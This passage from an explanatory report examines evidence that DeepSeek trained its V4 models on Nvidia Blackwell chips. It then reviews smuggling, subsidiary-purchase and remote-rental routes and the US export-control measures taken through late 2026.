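The timing also fits the earlier reports. Huawei was already working with V4 in late February, and pre-training a model of this size would probably have taken two or three months. DeepSeek must therefore have generated the starting values by about the end of 2025, when The Information's sources were describing a new model in development on several thousand Blackwell chips. Barmann (2026) wrote in *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* that the Chinese companies had begun training on these chips only between April and October 2026, but those are the models' release dates, so the training began earlier.

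### Can Huawei's claim also be true?

Huawei's claim that its Ascend chips did part of Flash's training is compatible with DePue's evidence, which is about how the training started. If DeepSeek pre-trained Flash on Blackwell and did some of the post-training on Ascend, the rows for unused tokens would still contain the values a B200 or B300 wrote months earlier, and the Ascend chips would leave no trace of the kind DePue looked for.

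DeepSeek could also have begun pre-training on Blackwell and moved to Ascend before the end. The published weights would look the same. This is less likely, given DeepSeek's reported trouble training on Ascend in 2025, but DePue's results don't rule it out.

He does rule out that DeepSeek built Flash on Ascend chips from the start, which is the version most flattering to Huawei. Ascend chips have their own processor cores and random-number software, so they would not have produced 445 rows identical to a Blackwell chip's output.

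### What the fingerprint can't show

DePue states that his findings don't establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. A B200 produces the same numbers in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia, so the weights don't show where it was used. He knows of no report that the United States has licensed Blackwell chips for export to China, but Chinese companies can rent them in other countries. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), published two days before the study.

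V4's published weights make it likely that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwell chips, as the official claimed, but they provide no support for the official's other claim, that those chips were in China.

Flash's layout fits the smuggling story better than Pro's does, though this is only a small clue. The smugglers in The Information's account preferred servers with eight chips. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 in servers of that kind, which fits Flash. Pro fits the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips that are much harder to take apart and carry across a border. DeepSeek may have used two sites, and one of them may have been abroad.

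### How others reported and checked the study

In an X post quoted by PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue called the results "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. That claim is stronger than anything in his written summary. The Polish magazine was more careful, calling the evidence only circumstantial. "Conclusive" fairly describes the evidence that Flash started on Blackwell, but it overstates the evidence that all the training was done on Blackwell.

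TechCrunch covered the study on 13 November and said in its headline that banned chips were "behind" China's most powerful models. The article appears in Ukrainian in Сизов (2026), *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*. TechCrunch wrote that the models showed signs of training on Blackwell, which, as Owen points out, goes further than what DePue had measured. But it also said that DeepSeek and the others had not necessarily done all their training on Nvidia chips, or broken the law, since the chips might have been in a data centre abroad.

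Some retellings were less careful. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* described the patterns as consistent "only" with Blackwell, but mentioned the AMD alternative a few paragraphs later. It also misreported DePue's estimate of $150 million to $200 million for the largest single cluster as a cost for each company.

The study came out in the same week that Jensen Huang left Nvidia in a scandal over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a company the United States suspects of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The timing brought the study far more attention than a paper about random numbers would normally get and encouraged people to connect the two events. Barmann suggested that the findings pointed to Megaspeed as a possible source of the Blackwell chips. Nothing in the weights supports this, because a chip's thread count is the same whoever supplied it.

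Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the evidence strong and the method "clever yet simple". It also said people in the industry already regarded Chinese access to Blackwell, "whether physically or virtually", as an open secret.

DePue put his checking code and samples of the weights on GitHub so that others could repeat part of the work. According to SecurityLab, nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings as of 16 November, four days after publication. The Flash result should be among the easiest to check, since this takes only the published weights, the seed and a few minutes on a rented B300.

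The estimates of how many chips each company used are much less certain. SecurityLab's figures of about 3,000 chips for V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3 are higher than those in DePue's tables, which he probably revised after publication. DePue says he has little confidence in the estimates, and none of the evidence about the type of chip depends on them.

Sizov's version of the TechCrunch article includes no reply from DeepSeek or Nvidia. China Money Network repeated a comment by Nvidia about smuggling, but Nvidia made that comment in December 2025 and wasn't responding to DePue.

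In the summer of 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, citing American intelligence, said that Moonshot had gained access to banned Nvidia chips. DePue later found the Blackwell fingerprint in Moonshot's Kimi K3. US officials had accused two Chinese developers of using Blackwell-class hardware, and both times the technical evidence supported them on the type of chip. That makes it more likely that the official who spoke to Reuters in February had real intelligence about DeepSeek and was not just repeating the press. It lends less support to the official's statement about Inner Mongolia, because Kratsios said Moonshot's chips were in Thailand.

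## How could Blackwell chips have reached DeepSeek, and what has the US government done?

If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, as the fingerprint in the weights suggests, smugglers could have brought the chips into China, a subsidiary abroad could have bought them, or DeepSeek could have rented time on them in a foreign data centre. The legal status of these routes differs greatly. By early December 2026, US officials had accused DeepSeek of wrongdoing more than once, but there was no public sign that the government had charged the company, sanctioned it or put it on the main US trade blacklist.

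| Route | Legal position while DeepSeek was training V4 | Public evidence about DeepSeek | Fit with a cluster in Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China | Illegal | Anonymous officials and The Information's six sources | Good |
| Purchase by a subsidiary abroad | Disputed | None known | Poor, unless someone later moved the chips to China illegally |
| Remote use of a data centre abroad | Widely treated as legal | None known | None |

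### Chips brought into China without a licence

US export rules apply to a chip wherever it goes. Moving a Blackwell server from Malaysia to China is a "re-export", which needs a licence like a shipment from California, and the US government was refusing such licences. The rules also forbid anyone to buy or use an item they know was exported illegally. DeepSeek could therefore be liable even if other people did the smuggling, although US authorities would have little practical power over a company based in Hangzhou.

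This is the only route that anyone has publicly tied to DeepSeek. Besides The Information's sources and the official who spoke in February, a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published by Reuters on 16 June 2026, repeated this claim. The method matches the one The Information described. But this official was also anonymous, and said that DeepSeek had tried, which leaves open whether it succeeded.

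DeepSeek might have bought the chips from resellers in China instead of smuggling them in itself, though several thousand Blackwells would have been a very large order. According to one of Reuters' sources, US officials identified dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 that were selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

The best-known suspected supplier is Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. Nothing public connects Megaspeed to DeepSeek, but the dates don't rule it out as a supplier, because chips it had bought by then could have been in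 China before V4's training began.

### Purchase through a subsidiary abroad

A Chinese company could also have used a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore to buy Blackwell servers and run them there. In June, The Next Web reported that Trump administration officials feared Chinese firms such as Alibaba had been able to do this legally in most countries outside China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*).

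The doubt about the law goes back to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control access to AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that parts of the rule had restated older guidance, and companies could no longer be sure whether those parts still applied. Companies still needed a licence to ship to businesses with Chinese headquarters, but the government did not enforce this requirement consistently for those businesses' foreign subsidiaries.

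The gap lasted from May 2025 until at least the following summer, which covers the months when DeepSeek must have obtained its chips and trained V4. DeepSeek could therefore have used this route, but no known report names a foreign DeepSeek subsidiary that bought Blackwells. The shell companies that the State Department official mentioned are different because they hide the real buyer, whereas Alibaba's subsidiaries could have bought chips under a known name.

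A purchase of this kind would not explain a cluster in Inner Mongolia. Someone would still have had to take the servers into China, which would have been smuggling even if the original sale was lawful.

### Remote use of a data centre abroad

Renting is the simplest of the three. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand, and the owner is usually a local or international company. The Chinese customer sends its data and code over the internet and downloads the trained model's weights. Wright (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China’s Remote Access to American AI Chips* that Chinese firms had made many such arrangements in Southeast Asia.

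Until November 2026 most people in the industry treated this kind of remote access as legal. The new rule contains statements about the legal status of earlier remote access that Morrison Foerster call "contestable", so the government might now argue that some past arrangements broke the rules. Any such case would probably be against the data centre or its suppliers, who controlled the hardware.

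There is no public evidence that DeepSeek rented Blackwell chips. If it trained all of V4 on rented chips, the official was wrong about Inner Mongolia. If it rented chips only for Pro, the official could still have been right about Flash.

Smuggling is the most likely source of at least some of the chips on the evidence so far, mainly because several people who appear to have access to information have said so, and nobody has made a comparable claim for the alternatives. This is still an allegation, and a customs record, a server's serial number or a named witness would be much better evidence than another anonymous official's claim.

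### What the US government did after the allegation

The government's first public moves that spring were about the copying of American AI models. On 23 April a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take American AI technology. The State Department followed with a diplomatic cable, which the press reported on 24 April, the day DeepSeek released V4. Neither the memo nor the cable restricted what a company could buy.

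In June, the US government issued guidance intended to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through their overseas subsidiaries. Stanciuc pointed out that the chips might already have moved by then. The guidance certainly came too late to affect V4, which DeepSeek had released six weeks earlier.

The next change to the chip rules, in November, was much more substantial than the September advisory on distillation.

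The Commerce Department announced an interim final rule on remote access in a 15 November press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The department filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Because the rule is interim, the department can still change it, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

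The rule does two things that matter here:

- It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.
- It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

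"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, using the measure in the January rule. A B200 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is:

2,500 × 16 = 40,000

The limit therefore corresponds to:

12,000,000 / 40,000 = 300 chips

Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Pro was 2,000 to 2,500 chips, about seven or eight times the limit. With only 300 B200s at the same assumed efficiency, pre-training would have taken about 14 months for V4-Pro and less than four for V4-Flash. A company could therefore still pre-train a model like Flash on rented Blackwells without crossing the limit, if it could wait that long and no other Chinese customer was using the same data centre.

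Splitting a large job among several sites would not get round the limit, because the rule adds together data centres networked to work as one. Post-training might be easier to divide, since a developer using DeepSeek's approach could in principle train each specialist model at a separate site.

An operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer also needs a licence if the rental takes it over the limit. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster.

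These controls depend on what the supplier or operator knows about the customer. A Chinese developer that hid behind a shell company might still evade them, as a smuggler might.

The rule could make smuggling harder, though it doesn't directly affect a cluster in Inner Mongolia, since shipping Blackwells there was already illegal. According to The Information, the scheme began with lawful purchases for data centres in Southeast Asia. Most such purchases in the main countries involved now need a licence, so the government can review the buyer before Nvidia or a server maker ships anything, but it still has to notice if the servers later go missing.

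DePue published the fingerprint study four days before the Commerce Department filed the rule, but the study is very unlikely to have caused it, because the rule had been in preparation for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that issuing it could help the department answer its critics. The department's press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Departments don't usually say this about their own regulations, and it reads like a public reminder that Commerce had not been pushing for the rule.

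### DeepSeek's legal status

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign companies and organisations. American goods, software and technology can't go to a listed company without a licence, which the department is likely to refuse. Representatives of several departments decide together whom to add, and the Commerce Department publishes the additions.

That committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but the Commerce Department had still not published the decision in June 2026, two people told Reuters. More than 100 companies were in this position, including DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade. Its under secretary for industry and security, Jeffrey Kessler, had avoided listing Chinese companies because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing, Reuters's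 sources said.

The department had ended its pause by 23 November, when it filed a rule adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its trade blacklist. The seven include several Megaspeed companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but not DeepSeek. Fox Business also reported the addition of Megaspeed (Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*).

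Even for those companies, the government cited only a "significant risk" that chips would be diverted to China. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, the rule does not say that any diversion occurred. A listing needs much less evidence than a criminal conviction, and the committee had already found the evidence against DeepSeek sufficient. The delay in its case therefore reflects trade diplomacy more than the strength of the evidence.

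The export rules already barred DeepSeek from getting Blackwells, so putting it on the list would not have changed that. A listing would have made it much harder for DeepSeek to buy the H200 legally, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had made possible for some Chinese customers in January. It would also have restricted DeepSeek's access to ordinary American products and software that most Chinese buyers can get without a licence. Americans could still have downloaded and used V4, because the list restricts what people send to a company, not what they get from it.

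China's foreign ministry gave its usual response to the June report. Its spokesperson, Lin Jian, said China opposed overstretching national security and misusing the Entity List to hold back Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The state-owned newspaper also quoted experts who called the delay a "positive signal" for relations. The Chinese government still has not said whether DeepSeek has Blackwell chips.

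### The inquiries into Nvidia's exports

The Megaspeed scandal led Congress to ask whether the Commerce Department had ignored evidence of smuggling. On 16 November, some former officials alleged that it had, in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. They also described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They may have grievances, but the long pause in the Entity List is consistent with their account.

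Lutnick faces a more specific accusation, that he disregarded other officials' warnings about Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *US Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify to Congress in Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee invited him to a public hearing on 10 December, but he withdrew. After the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him to appear, Lutnick agreed to answer questions under oath on 17 December. A department spokesperson said he looked forward to "clearing the air" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). The committee first planned a closed interview with a published transcript, but by 4 December the session was set to be public (Faisal, 2026, *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips*).

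Senators are mainly interested in Megaspeed, and Scott's order to preserve documents covers Nvidia's dealings with that company, but DeepSeek could still come up. Lutnick is best placed to explain why his department left an approved listing unpublished for so long, and whether it ever looked for the cluster in Inner Mongolia. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) already raised Nvidia's work with DeepSeek as a national security problem in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January.

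That letter quotes Nvidia as explaining that it worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel". Nvidia presumably meant that the more developers build on its chips, the more useful the chips become to everyone else. Helping a Chinese customer use chips it had bought lawfully did not breach the export rules. The letter also predates the official's claim about Blackwell.

Nvidia has become more accommodating since December 2025, when it called the smuggling story "far-fetched". On 30 November it announced expanded export control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, was due to testify to Congress that week, so the company had an obvious reason to announce something. In The Information's account, the smugglers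 waited until the inspectors had left, so a single inspection after installation is not enough. Nvidia would need to check whether the servers are still there months later.

Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia in criminal cases about possible smuggling to China. They are treating the company as a witness rather than the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). No public report links any of the cases to DeepSeek.

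### Tighter controls or legal sales?

Both sides of the argument about chip exports can cite DeepSeek's case. Those who want tighter controls see a company that got restricted chips because the government didn't enforce its own rules. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the Entity List to the arcade game whack-a-mole. Smugglers can set up a new company quickly, so the list soon stops working if nobody updates it for months.

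According to Wright, Lutnick has argued that tighter restrictions on Nvidia could have escalated the trade war with China. That risk is serious because American manufacturers, including defence firms, depend on Chinese rare earth minerals. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, have reportedly accused Lutnick of being too lenient. The administration has not consistently taken either side. In the week it restricted remote access, it was also preparing to name Nvidia a "national champion", which could speed up approval of export licences.

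Supporters of legal sales can answer that DeepSeek would have had less reason to smuggle if it could have bought good chips openly, and that the United States could then have seen who was buying them. But Blackwell chips were not among those offered for legal sale, and a company that wanted the best chips might have bought H200s and still smuggled Blackwells.

H200s would have been enough to train V4. Pre-training V4-Pro in two months would take about 5,500 Hopper chips, less than 0.2 percent of the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario. Legal sales might have removed the need to smuggle, but they would have given DeepSeek the same ability to train V4 that smuggling allegedly did. Someone who mainly wants Nvidia to be paid and Huawei to have fewer customers could reasonably accept that, but it should be unattractive to anyone who objects to DeepSeek having that ability.

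The right remedy also depends on how DeepSeek got the chips. If smugglers took them to Inner Mongolia, that was already illegal, and the government needed to enforce the law better. If DeepSeek rented them abroad, that was probably legal at the time, and the remedy was a new rule, which the administration did not issue until seven months after V4 came out.
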